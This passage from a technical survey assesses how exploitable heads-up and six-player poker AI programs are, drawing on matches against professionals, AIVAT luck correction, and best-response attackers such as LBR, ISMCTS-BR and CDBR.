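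The theorem covers only subgames that the solver follows to the end of the hand, so it doesn't apply to Pluribus's flop searches with three or more players. It also limits only how much worse a new strategy can be than the blueprint, so if the blueprint is highly exploitable, a strategy found by search could pass the check and still be highly exploitable.

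## What the matches against professionals show, 2015–2019

Nobody has published a best-response test of Libratus or Pluribus, so their matches against professionals are the closest thing to an attack on either program. Any opponent's expected winnings against a heads-up program, including a professional's, are a lower bound on its exploitability. The table gives the results from the program's side. The margins for Claudico and Libratus are estimates, explained below.

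| Program | Opponents | Hands | Prize money | Win rate (mbb/h) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | 4 specialists | 80,000 | $100,000 | −91 | About 100 to 165 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | C$8,750 | 486 | 40 |
| Libratus, 2017 | 4 specialists | 120,000 | $200,000 | 147 | About 80 |
| Pluribus, 2019, one copy and five people | 13 professionals in rotation | 10,000 | $50,000 | 48 | 49 |
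| Pluribus, 2019, five copies and one person | Darren Elias, Chris Ferguson | 10,000 | $6,000 | 32 | 29 |
| Pluribus, 2019, five copies and one person | Linus Loeliger | 5,000 | – | 5 | 20 |

### The players and their incentives

Claudico played 20,000 hands against each of Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk. Together they won 732,713 chips, with a big blind of 100. Li won 529,000, Polk 213,000 and Kim 70,000, while Les lost 80,000. Moravčík and colleagues quote a description of this as a "huge margin of victory", but also cite the match as a sign that even 80,000 hands may be too few to separate players of considerably different skill.

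DeepStack's 33 opponents came from 17 countries and played online. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 hands, at up to four tables at once, and only the top three finishers won prizes. Eleven players completed their matches, one of them late. DeepStack beat these 11 by an average of 394 mbb/h. Its margin was statistically significant against all of them except Martin Sturc, who lost 70 ± 119 mbb/h. The individual results imply that the other 22 lost an average of about 742 mbb/h, almost exactly what they would have lost by folding every hand. Two of the 11 finishers lost even more, about 1,000 mbb/h.

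Much of DeepStack's 486 mbb/h therefore came from very poor play by some of its opponents. The result doesn't show that DeepStack was stronger than Libratus, which won at a lower rate but against specialists in heads-up no-limit. Brown and Sandholm point out that DeepStack's opponents did not specialize in that game.

Libratus played 30,000 hands against each of Kim, Les, Jimmy Chou and Daniel McAulay. Kim lost about 29 mbb/h, McAulay 93, Chou 174 and Les 293. Li and Polk, who had earned the team's entire net profit against Claudico, did not take part. The organizers guaranteed each player $20,000 and divided the remaining $120,000 according to how far each finished ahead of the worst of the four. The total paid to the team did not depend on its result against Libratus, so the players were competing with one another for the money.

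In Pluribus's main match, five professionals at a time played with one copy of the program. Brown and Sandholm (2019) explain in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that each person earned a dollar per hand, plus or minus half a cent for every mbb/h they won or lost, up to 60 cents either way. Within those limits, the incentive was the same as playing with a big blind of $5.

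In the other format, one person played against five copies of Pluribus. Elias lost 40 mbb/h and Ferguson lost 25. Facebook AI (2019), which developed Pluribus with Carnegie Mellon, reports that Loeliger, whom many consider the best player in six-player cash games, later lost 5 mbb/h with a standard error of 10. That result is indistinguishable from breaking even. These matches were in effect a weak test of the deviation gain, with a person as the attacker.

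### Correcting for luck

Sturc finished 515 mbb/h ahead of DeepStack in chips, but his estimated result after correcting for luck was a slight loss. The correction uses AIVAT, which estimates how much luck each random event contributed and subtracts that amount from the result.

Suppose a program bets half the time with a certain hand and checks half the time, and an estimate values betting at 3 big blinds and checking at 1. The average is 2. If the program happens to bet and goes on to win 10, AIVAT records 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. If it happens to check, AIVAT adds 1 to the result instead. In general, if the program chooses action a* and then wins x, the corrected result is

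x − ṽ(a*) + Σ σ(a) ṽ(a)

where σ(a) is the probability of each action and ṽ(a) is its estimated value. The corrections average out to zero over the program's random choices, so they don't bias the win rate even if the estimates are wrong. Better estimates only remove more of the noise.

AIVAT treats the cards in the same way. If the last card raises the program's estimated winnings from 2 to 12, AIVAT subtracts 10. It also averages over the hands the program could have held, because the program can calculate how it would have played each one. It can't correct for human players' choices, because nobody knows how likely each choice was.

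AIVAT reduced DeepStack's margin of error from 220 to 40 mbb/h and changed its win rate only from 492 to 486 mbb/h. For Pluribus, it reduced the variance by a factor of about nine. Without AIVAT, the margin of error in the match against five people would have been about 147 mbb/h, three times the win rate.

Even with the correction, that match is weaker evidence than the others. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. The two-sided interval in the table just includes zero. The professionals also played 13 more hands than planned, which would have raised Pluribus's win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/h if included. Facebook AI gives a p-value of 0.021, probably because it counts those 13 hands.

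### How many hands it takes

A 95% margin of error equals 1.96 × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the result of one hand and n is the number of hands. DeepStack's uncorrected margin of 220 mbb/h therefore implies

s = 220 × √44,852 / 1.96 ≈ 23,800 mbb

or roughly 24 big blinds. To measure a win rate to within 50 mbb/h, a match needs

n = (1.96 × 23,800 / 50)² ≈ 870,000 hands

In the DeepStack study, people spent an average of 37 seconds per hand on their decisions, and DeepStack spent 7. At that pace, one person at one table would need almost 10,800 hours. The next table shows how much AIVAT helps.

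| Desired margin (mbb/h) | Hands without AIVAT | Hands with AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 217,000 | 7,200 |
| 50 | 870,000 | 29,000 |
| 10 | 21.7 million | 718,000 |

For Libratus, Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/h and a standard deviation of about 14 big blinds per hand. The standard deviation is lower than DeepStack's partly because, when a player went all in before the last card, the organizers averaged the result over all the cards that could still come. The calculation treats the hands as independent, although both sides adapted during the match.

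If Claudico's standard deviation was between 14 and 24 big blinds, its margin of error was between about 100 and 165 mbb/h, so its loss of 91 mbb/h could have been bad luck. Brown and Sandholm write that Libratus beat each of the four players. It did win chips from each, but the margin of error for each player was about 160 mbb/h, so Kim, who lost 29 mbb/h, may have been better than Libratus.

Playing more hands would give a more precise win rate but would not measure exploitability. A million more hands against Claudico would have given a better estimate of how much those four people could win, but not of how much a better attacker could have won.

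### What professionals leave untested

Professionals have won only a small part of what seems to have been available, judging by other measurements. In limit hold'em, they lost to Polaris, although its strategies were exploitable for more than 220 mbb/h. In no-limit, they won 91 mbb/h from Claudico, while LBR won more than 3,000 mbb/h from competition bots with a similar design. The second comparison is rough, because nobody has published an LBR result for Claudico and because Claudico computed new strategies on the river.

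One reason is that a person sees only a program's actions, while LBR can look up its probabilities immediately. Suppose a program calls a certain river bet 40% of the time when it should call 50%. An opponent would have to make that bet about 96 times to estimate the calling frequency to within 10 percentage points. If the situation came up once every 1,000 hands, this would take about 96,000 hands, most of the Libratus match.

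People also find it hard to tell whether an attack is working. After 3,000 hands, the margin of error on a player's uncorrected win rate is about 850 mbb/h. A player who found a strategy worth 500 mbb/h would still be behind at that point about one time in eight, and might abandon it. The professionals who played Pluribus did not learn their luck-corrected win rates until the experiment was over.

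Some of the most profitable attacks would look absurd to a professional. LBR got its best results against the competition bots by checking or calling until the turn with any two cards. Good players fold many of those hands early, and they are usually right to, since a version of the same plan lost 775 mbb/h to DeepStack. A player has to risk a loss of that size to find out whether the plan works against a new program. In the Libratus match, a player who tried it would have risked part of their own prize money to learn something their teammates could also use.

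Professionals also tend to play in familiar ways. Michael Gagliano, who faced Pluribus, said that it made several plays "that humans simply are not making at all", especially in its choice of bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm suggest that Ferguson may have lost less than Elias partly because he tended to fold in unfamiliar, difficult situations. Folding there is a sensible way to limit losses, but a program's undiscovered flaws are likely to be in those situations, so a player who avoids them tests less of its strategy.

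### The case for taking the matches seriously

Libratus's opponents were far better able to exploit it than an ordinary professional playing online would be. Every evening, they received records of the day's hands, including the cards Libratus had held when it folded. They spent hours each day studying these records with software, and they brought in outsiders to help. They shared what they found and coordinated their search for weaknesses. The organizers gave them programmable keys for making bets of unusual fractions of the pot, a kind that had troubled earlier programs. Kim and Les had already played Claudico, a program from the same laboratory.

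Claudico's opponents had also shown that people can profit from a program's flaws without seeing its probabilities. They won some of their chips when Claudico folded after losing track of the pot's size. A few strange folds can reveal how a program is misreading bets, so a person doesn't need thousands of hands to notice such a mistake.

Libratus's win rate showed no sign of the decline that would be expected if the professionals had been learning to beat it. It was ahead by 1,194,402 chips after 16 days and gained another 571,848 in the last four. Assuming the same number of hands each day, its win rate rose from about 124 mbb/h in the first 16 days to 238 mbb/h in the last four, though the increase is within the margin of error.

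The match is good evidence that Libratus had no flaw that was both very large and easy to find. Against such opponents, a program that misread bets as badly as the early ones did would probably have lost heavily within 20 days. The match is much weaker evidence about flaws worth a few hundred mbb/h, since specialists failed to profit from flaws of that size in Polaris. Libratus also added responses to its opponents' favorite bets overnight, so they never had a fixed program to study.

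The argument is less convincing for Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm write that its steady results over 10,000 hands suggest that the professionals could not find weaknesses to exploit. Facebook AI adds that the professionals had ample time to search for weaknesses and adapt. But the standard error for the whole match was 25 mbb/h, so the difference between its two halves had a standard error of about 50. The professionals could have improved by almost 100 mbb/h from the first half to the second without the change being statistically significant.

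They also had fewer opportunities than Libratus's opponents. Each played an average of about 3,800 hands, with four other people at the table to think about. According to Brown and Sandholm, the organizers told the players not to use software to form their strategy during play and asked them not to mention the experiment to anyone during it. That ruled out the kind of shared analysis Libratus's opponents did every evening.

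People have found such weaknesses in other games. Brown and Sandholm note that programs beat top players at the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2, but that people learned to beat the programs with more experience. Since skilled people can find a program's weaknesses, their failure against Libratus is more meaningful, but an early victory over experts can be misleading. Players could not keep practicing against Libratus or Pluribus at home because the programs' developers withheld the code.

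A flaw worth 300 mbb/h may not matter in practice if no person can find it. Someone who wants to win chips from people could do better with a program that has such a flaw than with one that is exploitable for only 50 mbb/h but plays less profitably. A less exploitable program can also lose to a more exploitable one, as the CFR-BR strategies did in limit hold'em.

This is a sound reason not to rank programs by exploitability alone, but it doesn't show that any of them has low exploitability. It also applies only when the opponents are people playing without help. Someone with a copy of the program could calculate its probabilities and use them as LBR does, even if they were much worse at poker than Kim or Loeliger.

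Pluribus was built to beat professionals, so a match against them directly tests whether it met that goal. DeepStack's main goal, according to Moravčík and colleagues, was to minimize exploitability, which a match can't directly test.

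## ReBeL, Supremus and Student of Games, 2020–2023

Three later heads-up agents kept DeepStack's main idea, a neural network that takes both players' ranges and estimates the value of each hand. ReBeL changed how the network learns, Supremus trained it on many more situations, and Student of Games extended the approach to other kinds of games. LBR lost to all three by hundreds of mbb/h, so it gave no positive lower bound on their exploitability.

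### ReBeL: learning from self-play

ReBeL comes from Facebook AI Research. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, explain its central idea with a simple card game. Two players each receive one of 52 cards and may fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probabilities of folding, calling and raising with each possible card, 156 numbers in all. A referee who can see the cards then draws the action using the probabilities for the player's actual card. Both players hear the announcement, so they can update both ranges with Bayes' rule.

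If the players know each other's strategies, this game is strategically identical to the original, but both players have the same information. Each position, called a public belief state, consists of the public information and both players' ranges. A program can learn to play from such positions by combining search with self-play, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go.

At the start of a hand, ReBeL solves the game to the end of the betting round with a version of CFR, using its network's estimates for everything after that. It adds the values it finds to its training data. It then picks one of the solver's iterations at random, follows that iteration's strategy to the end of the round, and solves again from there. During training, one player acts at random a quarter of the time so that the network also learns about unusual situations.

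DeepStack's networks learned from randomly generated situations instead. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones at random, and in their test, a network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful. This was not a fair test of DeepStack, which used poker knowledge to generate more realistic ranges and compressed them by sorting hands into 1,000 groups. *Analysis and Optimization of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2018) names this compression as a possible cause of wrong predictions, which could make a strategy highly exploitable. ReBeL's network takes a separate probability for each of the 1,326 possible hands, for each player.

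ReBeL always stops its search at the end of the current round, while DeepStack solves to the end of the hand from the turn onward. ReBeL's single network must therefore learn six layers of values, each depending on the next, compared with three for DeepStack. Generating ReBeL's training data took 90 machines with eight graphics processors each.

### What the convergence result covers

ReBeL also has a new way to search safely during play. Suppose that in the version of rock-paper-scissors used earlier to explain Modicum, a solver finds that the first player chooses rock 40.01% of the time, paper 39.99% and scissors 20%. A second player who treats these numbers as fixed would do best to always play paper, but would then lose every time to an opponent who knew this and played scissors.

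DeepStack avoids this problem by limiting what the opponent can earn. ReBeL instead picks a random iteration of its solver and assumes both players follow the strategy from that iteration. Any one iteration may produce a poor response, such as always playing rock, but the responses average out to an equilibrium strategy. An opponent who knows the algorithm still can't tell which iteration ReBeL picked.

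If the network's error is at most δ and each search runs T iterations, then ReBeL's exploitability is at most

C₁δ + C₂/√T

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the game. (The paper's statement of the theorem also multiplies the second term by δ, but its proof does not. With that extra factor, a perfect network would make even a single iteration exact.) A separate theorem shows that self-play training can produce a sufficiently accurate value function, if that function can memorize every situation it has seen and training continues indefinitely.

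The poker program departs from these conditions. It considers at most nine actions at a time, although it adds an opponent's off-menu bet to the game before responding. It also uses a shortcut in its solver. The network receives ranges from the average strategy so far, but the solver needs values for the current iteration t. ReBeL estimates them by subtraction, as

t × (value for the average after t iterations) − (t − 1) × (value for the average after t − 1)

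This is exact only if later play stays the same between iterations. Brown and colleagues say it is still an open question whether the shortcut is sound in general, though it converged in every small poker game they tried.

### ReBeL's results

In the closest test to real poker, both players automatically check or call until the turn, when the pot holds 20 big blinds, and then play normally except that they can use at most three bet sizes. Brown and colleagues trained ReBeL on this game with varying cards and stacks, then measured its exploitability for one fixed set of four public cards. ReBeL was about as exploitable as the strategy produced by 125 iterations of CFR on the whole game. Brown and colleagues note that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. They plot the exploitability but don't list it in mbb/h. As in the hold'em experiments behind Libratus, limiting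 the bet sizes makes the measurement possible but leaves most bet sizes untested.

ReBeL also played Liar's Dice, in which players roll dice in secret and make increasingly high bids about what everyone has rolled. In the versions with one five-sided die, one six-sided die and two three-sided dice per player, ReBeL's exploitability was 0.015, 0.024 and 0.017 points per game, respectively. CFR, run on the whole game for the same 1,024 iterations, reached 0.001 to 0.002. ReBeL's figures are upper bounds because they come from averaging a finite number of its randomized strategies, which leaves noise that the best response can also exploit.

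In full no-limit hold'em, ReBeL beat Slumbot by 45 ± 10 mbb/h and Baby Tartanian8 by 9 ± 8 mbb/h. Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by 63 ± 28 mbb/h. ReBeL also beat Dong Kim by 165 ± 135 mbb/h over 7,500 hands. These are 95% margins, equal to 1.96 times the standard errors that Brown and colleagues report.

In the LBR test, the attacker had to call in the first two rounds. On the turn and river, it could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. The attacker lost 881 ± 184 mbb/h, more than a player loses by folding every hand.

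### Supremus: DeepStack's method with more computation

In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) asked why few other researchers had adopted DeepStack's networks. Their program, Supremus, keeps the design of those networks, including the 1,000 hand groups, and improves almost everything else.

Supremus's solver uses a variant of CFR called DCFR+, which ignores the first 100 iterations when averaging its strategies and gives later ones steadily more weight. The solver runs entirely on a graphics processor and completes 1,000 iterations on the flop in 0.8 seconds, more than six times as fast as DeepStack. This leaves time to consider more bet sizes. For its own next action, Supremus considers six sizes between a third of the pot and twice the pot, as well as all-in.

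Supremus also uses a network at the end of every round before the river. To train its networks, Zarick and colleagues solved 20 million random situations on the turn, twice as many as for DeepStack, and 5 million on the flop, five times as many. They also solved 50 million on the river, where DeepStack had no network. They ran 4,000 iterations for each situation, four times as many as DeepStack's builders used on the turn.

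The Supremus paper reports that Supremus reaches an exploitability of 3 mbb/h more than 5,000 times faster than DeepStack on the same hardware. This figure appears to measure how close the solver comes to an equilibrium of its own lookahead, treating the network's estimates as correct. It can't be Supremus's exploitability in the full game, which nobody can compute. The paper adds the two seats' losses without halving them, so the figure would be 1.5 mbb/h by the definition used here. It reports no exact exploitability for Supremus in a smaller game.

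Supremus beat Slumbot by 176 ± 86 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. It won 951 ± 188 mbb/h against a local best response (LBR) opponent that could only fold or call.

### The DeepStack reimplementation

For comparison, Zarick and colleagues built their own version of DeepStack, which lost to Slumbot by 63 mbb/h over 150,000 hands. The table compares the three programs. The loss figures in it are average Huber losses on situations not used in training.

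| | DeepStack | Reimplementation | Supremus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn network's loss | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| Flop network's loss | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.011 |
| On the turn, solves to | End of the hand | Start of the river | Start of the river |
| Result against Slumbot (mbb/h) | – | −63 ± 78 | 176 ± 86 |

The paper gives the reimplementation's result against Slumbot as −63 ± 40 mbb/h and calls the loss considerable, but the 40 is one standard error. The number of hands supports this reading, since it implies a standard deviation of about 15 big blinds per hand, close to the figure for the Libratus match, whereas treating 40 as a 95% margin would imply only 8. Two equally strong programs would finish at least this far apart in about one match in nine. The match is therefore good evidence that the reimplementation was not much better than Slumbot, but weak evidence that it was worse. Supremus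 did 239 mbb/h better than the reimplementation against Slumbot, a difference of about four standard errors.

The match suggests that the original DeepStack might also have failed to beat Slumbot, which does no search. The reimplementation has the same network design and similar results against LBR, and its main networks fit their training problems better than the originals did. If the original was about as strong as the reimplementation, its large win over professionals is stronger evidence of their mistakes than of its advantage over other programs.

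Several differences keep the match from settling this. DeepStack's builders never published how they grouped river hands for its turn decisions, so Zarick and colleagues' reimplementation stopped the search at the river and used Supremus's river network. This may have made it weaker than the original. Brown and colleagues note that solving turn decisions through to the end of the hand leaves fewer layers of values to learn and fewer chances for errors to build up.

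The two programs may also have considered different bets. Zarick and colleagues list a bet of twice the pot among DeepStack's options for its next action and mention no restriction to particular rounds. Moravčík and colleagues list it only for the river.

To check that the reimplementation played like DeepStack, Zarick and colleagues compared how often each program folded when it was first to act in a hand. The rates were similar, mostly because both programs played nearly every hand from that position. The differences were among the weakest hands. DeepStack always played a ten and a two of different suits, while the reimplementation played them 38% of the time. The comparison does not cover later rounds, where the designs differ.

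If the reimplementation really loses to Slumbot, as the match suggests, it is exploitable for at least its average loss, even though LBR lost to it by 536 mbb/h. The match falls just short of proving that it loses, because the one-sided 95% lower bound on Slumbot's winnings is about −3 mbb/h.

### Student of Games: one search for several games

Student of Games, first released as Player of Games, uses one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues (2021) tested it in chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden player. It played chess and Go well but lost to AlphaZero, and it beat the best earlier program at Scotland Yard.

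DeepStack and ReBeL fix the shape of their lookahead tree before they start solving. Student of Games starts with a small tree and alternates between running CFR on it and adding new positions. It chooses where to add them by simulating hands, with half the actions selected by the current CFR strategy and half by a rule from AlphaZero that favors promising or rarely tried moves. In poker, it expands the tree ten times per decision and runs 100 CFR updates for each expansion.

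The Student of Games network learns both values and strategies from self-play. During each search, the program uses the network to evaluate many positions, and it later solves some of these more carefully to create new training examples.

Schmid and colleagues prove that after one solve and D re-solves, exploitability is at most

(5D + 2)(Fε + NU√(A/T))

Here ε is the error of the value function and T is the number of iterations. F and N measure the size of the search tree, U is the largest difference in value between two strategies, and A is the largest number of actions. Like DeepStack's, this theorem shows how errors add up but gives no useful number for full hold'em. The first factor is already 42 after eight re-solves.

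The theorem does improve on DeepStack's in how it defines the network's error. Suppose one player hides a coin heads up 50.1% of the time, and the other guesses which side is up. The guesser's best reply is always to name heads, so the exact values to the hider are −1 for heads and 1 for tails. If the hider shifts to 49.9%, the best reply becomes tails and the two values swap. A network that returns 0 for both sides has a total error of 2 by DeepStack's definition. But those are the correct values if the guesser names each side half the time, which earns only 0.002 less than the best reply. The new definition accepts values from any nearly optimal strategy, so a network can realistically learn to meet it.

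Schmid and colleagues measured exact exploitability in Leduc hold'em and on a small Scotland Yard map. The program's search is partly random and depends on its earlier searches, so they measured 50 complete strategies built from different random seeds. Exploitability fell as the network trained longer and as the program searched more. They plot these results but don't list final figures. For comparison, they list the lowest exploitability that several standard methods reached in Leduc hold'em. A search method that guesses the hidden cards was exploitable for 465 thousandths of a chip per hand, a policy-gradient learner for 78, and a deep Q-learning program for about 900.

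In full hold'em, Student of Games beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/h over 3.1 million hands. LBR, which could only fold or call in all four rounds, lost to Student of Games by 434 ± 9 mbb/h. The paper's text gives the ± 3 as a 95% interval, but its table gives both ± values as one standard error. The win over Slumbot is statistically significant either way.

### What the LBR comparison can bear

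The table gives LBR's winnings with 95% margins. It includes Full Cards, Lisý and Bowling's control program, which has four actions and no card abstraction.

| Program | LBR's options before the turn | LBR's options on the turn and river | LBR's winnings (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | Fold or call | Fold or call | −428 ± 87 |
| DeepStack reimplementation | Fold or call | Fold or call | −536 ± 133 |
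| Supremus | Fold or call | Fold or call | −951 ± 188 |
| Student of Games | Fold or call | Fold or call | −434 ± 9 |
| Full Cards (100 big blinds) | Fold or call | Fold or call | −424 ± 37 |
| DeepStack | Call only | Fold, call, pot, all-in | −383 ± 219 |
| ReBeL | Call only | Fold, call, pot, all-in | −881 ± 184 |
| Full Cards (100 big blinds) | Call only | Fold, call, pot, all-in | −536 ± 87 |

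If the 9 printed for Student of Games is one standard error, its 95% margin would be 18. The papers mix standard errors and 95% margins. Zarick and colleagues say that they use one standard error throughout, but they quote DeepStack's 95% margin of 87 unchanged, as do Schmid and colleagues. Brown and colleagues correctly converted DeepStack's 95% margin of 219 to a standard error of 112.

Supremus and ReBeL each won about 500 mbb/h more from LBR than DeepStack did in the same setting. That gap is too large to be luck, but the small differences among DeepStack, its reimplementation and Student of Games could be. ReBeL's result can't be compared directly with those of Supremus or Student of Games, because LBR had different options against ReBeL. Li and colleagues complained that papers on no-limit hold'em use different measures.

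The LBR results don't show that Supremus is less exploitable than DeepStack, although Zarick and colleagues conclude that they do. LBR's result is what it gains from a program's mistakes minus what it loses through its own. Suppose it gains 50 mbb/h and loses 480 against one program, for a result of −430, and gains 250 and loses 1,200 against another, for a result of −950. The second program would look less exploitable, even though LBR gained five times as much from its mistakes.

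Full Cards shows that this is a practical problem. When LBR could only fold or call, it did almost exactly as badly against Full Cards as against DeepStack and Student of Games. When it could also make pot-sized and all-in bets, it did worse against Full Cards than against DeepStack, even though Full Cards loses heavily when LBR uses other bet sizes.

A large win over LBR may partly reflect an agent's choice of bets. LBR calls too often because it ignores future betting, and an agent with many bet sizes has more ways to exploit those calls. Supremus has seven sizes for its next action, including all-in, while Student of Games has far fewer. Nobody has tested whether this explains the gap.

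The fold-or-call results show an improvement over the competition bots, all of which lost to LBR in this setting. But an attacker that never bets can't test how a program responds to bets, and the ReBeL test allowed only two common bet sizes, only from the turn on. Apart from Full Cards, DeepStack is the only program in the table with a published result against LBR using 56 bet sizes.

Such a test would be most informative for Student of Games. According to its supplement, the program considers only one bet size in each hand, drawn at random between half the pot and the full pot. The main text says it has four or five actions but doesn't list them. Schmid and colleagues cite DeepStack's LBR results as evidence that a program with a short list of bet sizes is hard to exploit if it uses the opponent's actual bet sizes. But DeepStack's lists always included an all-in bet. If the supplement is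 right, Student of Games doesn't consider bets larger than the pot until an opponent makes one.

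## Stronger best responses and newer agents, 2020–2026

LBR values every action as if nobody will bet again, so it can lose heavily to programs that still have large flaws. Two newer attackers replace that assumption. One plays many practice hands against its target to learn what each situation is worth against it. The other searches some way ahead and assumes that its target will play perfectly after that. Both have won more than 1,200 mbb/h from a version of Slumbot. The published evidence for agents released since 2022 is still mostly match results and LBR scores.

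### Learning a best response

Finbarr Timbers and colleagues introduced the first of these attackers, ISMCTS-BR, in *Approximate Exploitability*. Some papers call it ABR, for approximate best response. It relies on the fact that a program with a fixed strategy is, to its opponent, part of the environment, like the shuffled deck. Finding a best response is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner, and its optimal solution is an exact best response.

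ISMCTS-BR uses a form of the tree search behind AlphaZero. Before each of its actions, it runs many simulations of how the hand might continue:

1. It works out the target's exact range with Bayes' rule, as LBR does, and draws one hand for the target from that range.
2. It plays the hand forward. When the target has to act, its own strategy supplies the action. When the attacker has to act, it favors actions that have earned the most in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions that its neural network recommends and that it has rarely tried.
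3. When it reaches a situation it hasn't simulated before, the network estimates what the situation is worth. If the hand ends first, the attacker uses the actual result.
4. It adds this value to the average of every action that led there.

The attacker then chooses its real action according to how often the simulations chose each one. The hands it plays are used to train the network to predict their results and to give higher probability to the actions the search chose more often. The network's input includes only what the attacker could see, so its estimates are averages over the hands the target might hold. Earlier versions of this search didn't draw hands from the exact range, so they would not have found a best response even with unlimited search.

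In the earlier example of a program that folds too often, LBR bluffed on the flop, earning 0.4 big blinds, because it assigned checking a value of zero. A learning attacker that sometimes checks will earn 2 big blinds from the same bluff later, after the pot has grown. This raises its estimate of the value of checking, so it learns to delay the bluff.

The method requires a new training run for every target. Each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialized processors, and training took 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples, or about 205 million examples in all. Training on this scale is a serious obstacle when the target is a program like DeepStack, which takes seconds to make a decision. If each example came from a different situation and needed one three-second decision, the decisions alone would take almost 20 years on one graphics card. Tree search would require many more decisions.

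### Tests with a known answer

Timbers and colleagues first tried ISMCTS-BR on players whose exploitability they could calculate. The table compares it with LBR. The limit figures are half those in the paper because the paper adds the results from the two seats, while the table averages them.

| Game | Target | ISMCTS-BR (mbb/h) | LBR (mbb/h) | Exact best response (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
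| Limit | Always calls | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Limit | Acts at random | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |
| No-limit | Always calls | 49,700 | 49,000 | About 50,000 |
| No-limit | Calls or raises, half the time each | 47,900 | 24,400 | At most 50,000 |

In limit, LBR does very well against a player who always calls, because it correctly assumes that this player will never bet again. It does much worse when the target raises or folds at random. ISMCTS-BR makes no such assumption, but it has to find even obvious weaknesses by trial and error. Against a player who always raises, ISMCTS-BR won 89% of the maximum in limit and at least 77% in no-limit.

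The results also depend on how the attacker was trained. In limit hold'em, an early version of the paper reported 69% of the maximum against the player who always calls and 99% against the random player. The published version reported 97% and 90%.

A harder test used strategies produced by only ten iterations of CFR+ in seven small games, including versions of Scotland Yard and the card-bidding game Goofspiel. ISMCTS-BR won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what an exact best response would have won. Such percentages become less reliable as a strategy improves, because the same absolute error is then a larger share of the strategy's exploitability. They are therefore a poor guide to how well ISMCTS-BR would do against a strong hold'em program, whose remaining flaws may be both small and rare.

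A learned attack can also show how hard a flaw is to find. In Leduc hold'em, a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ is almost exactly as exploitable as a player who always folds (1.01 and 1.00 in the paper's units), but ISMCTS-BR needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy. This matters when the likely opponent is a person or a program with limited practice, although it doesn't change the worst case.

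The clearest evidence that a learned attack can miss a large weakness comes from Go. Timbers and colleagues trained two versions of AlphaZero, one of which won only 23% of its games against the other. The weaker version was harder to exploit. The attacker, ISMCTS-BR, won about 20% of its games against it and 40% against the stronger one. They then retrained the attacker, starting it against a version of AlphaZero that ran one simulation per move and working up through six stages to the full 800. Its win rate rose to around 90%.

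### Searching against a known strategy

Milec and colleagues' continual depth-limited best response (CDBR) uses the same kind of value function as DeepStack instead of learning a new one for each target. This function assumes perfect play from the depth limit onward.

CDBR is given its target's strategy. When it has to act, it builds a small game that runs from the current situation to a chosen depth. The target follows its real strategy in this game, and CFR+ finds the attacker's most profitable reply, using the value function for results past the chosen depth. CDBR then takes an action, updates both ranges, and repeats the process at its next decision. It doesn't need the added choice that makes DeepStack's re-solving safe, because it can compute from the target's strategy how the target reached the current situation.

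CDBR earns at least the game value if its value function is accurate. At the first step, it picks a strategy that does at least as well as an equilibrium strategy, which would earn at least the game value. At each later step, it replaces the perfect play it had assumed for the next part of the hand with the target's real play. Real play can't be harder to beat than perfect play, so the attacker's expected winnings can't fall. Errors in the value function and the solver weaken this guarantee, and they add up over the hand.

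LBR has no such protection. However, the assumption that keeps CDBR safe also makes it undervalue some profitable plays. Suppose calling a turn bet leads to a river where the attacker would lose 1 big blind on average against perfect play but win 3 against the target's actual play. If the search stops at the river, CDBR values the call at −1 and folds. ISMCTS-BR could learn the true value of 3 by playing the river against the target.

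Milec and colleagues measured how much this caution reduces an attacker's winnings against a player who acts at random. The table gives each attacker's winnings as a percentage of what an exact best response wins. "Best equilibrium" means the equilibrium strategy that wins the most from this player.

| Game | ISMCTS-BR | CDBR, one action ahead | CDBR, three ahead | CDBR, five ahead | Best equilibrium |
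|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 98 | 74.4 | 96 | 97.1 | 32.6 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 | 77.1 |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 | 50.4 |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97 | 90.7 | 100 | 100 | 45.9 |

Looking three actions ahead was enough to match or nearly match the learned attacker. The last column shows why match results need to be read with caution. In Leduc hold'em, even the most profitable equilibrium strategy wins less than a third of what could be won from an opponent who plays at random.

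### Three attackers against Slumbot

Slumbot is the only full no-limit program that all three attackers have faced. Its author, Eric Jackson, supplied the strategy. Timbers and colleagues describe their target as a best-effort reproduction of Slumbot 2016, built from Jackson's data files for that year, current code and a new configuration. Jackson later confirmed to Milec and colleagues that they had received the same strategy as Timbers and colleagues, and that it differs from the one Lisý and Bowling tested in 2016.

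Each attacker could fold, call, bet the pot or go all in, in any round. The margins are 95% intervals.

| Attacker | Winnings from the reproduced Slumbot (mbb/h) |
|---|---|
| ISMCTS-BR | 1,259 (no margin given) |
| LBR | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | 1,774 ± 137 |

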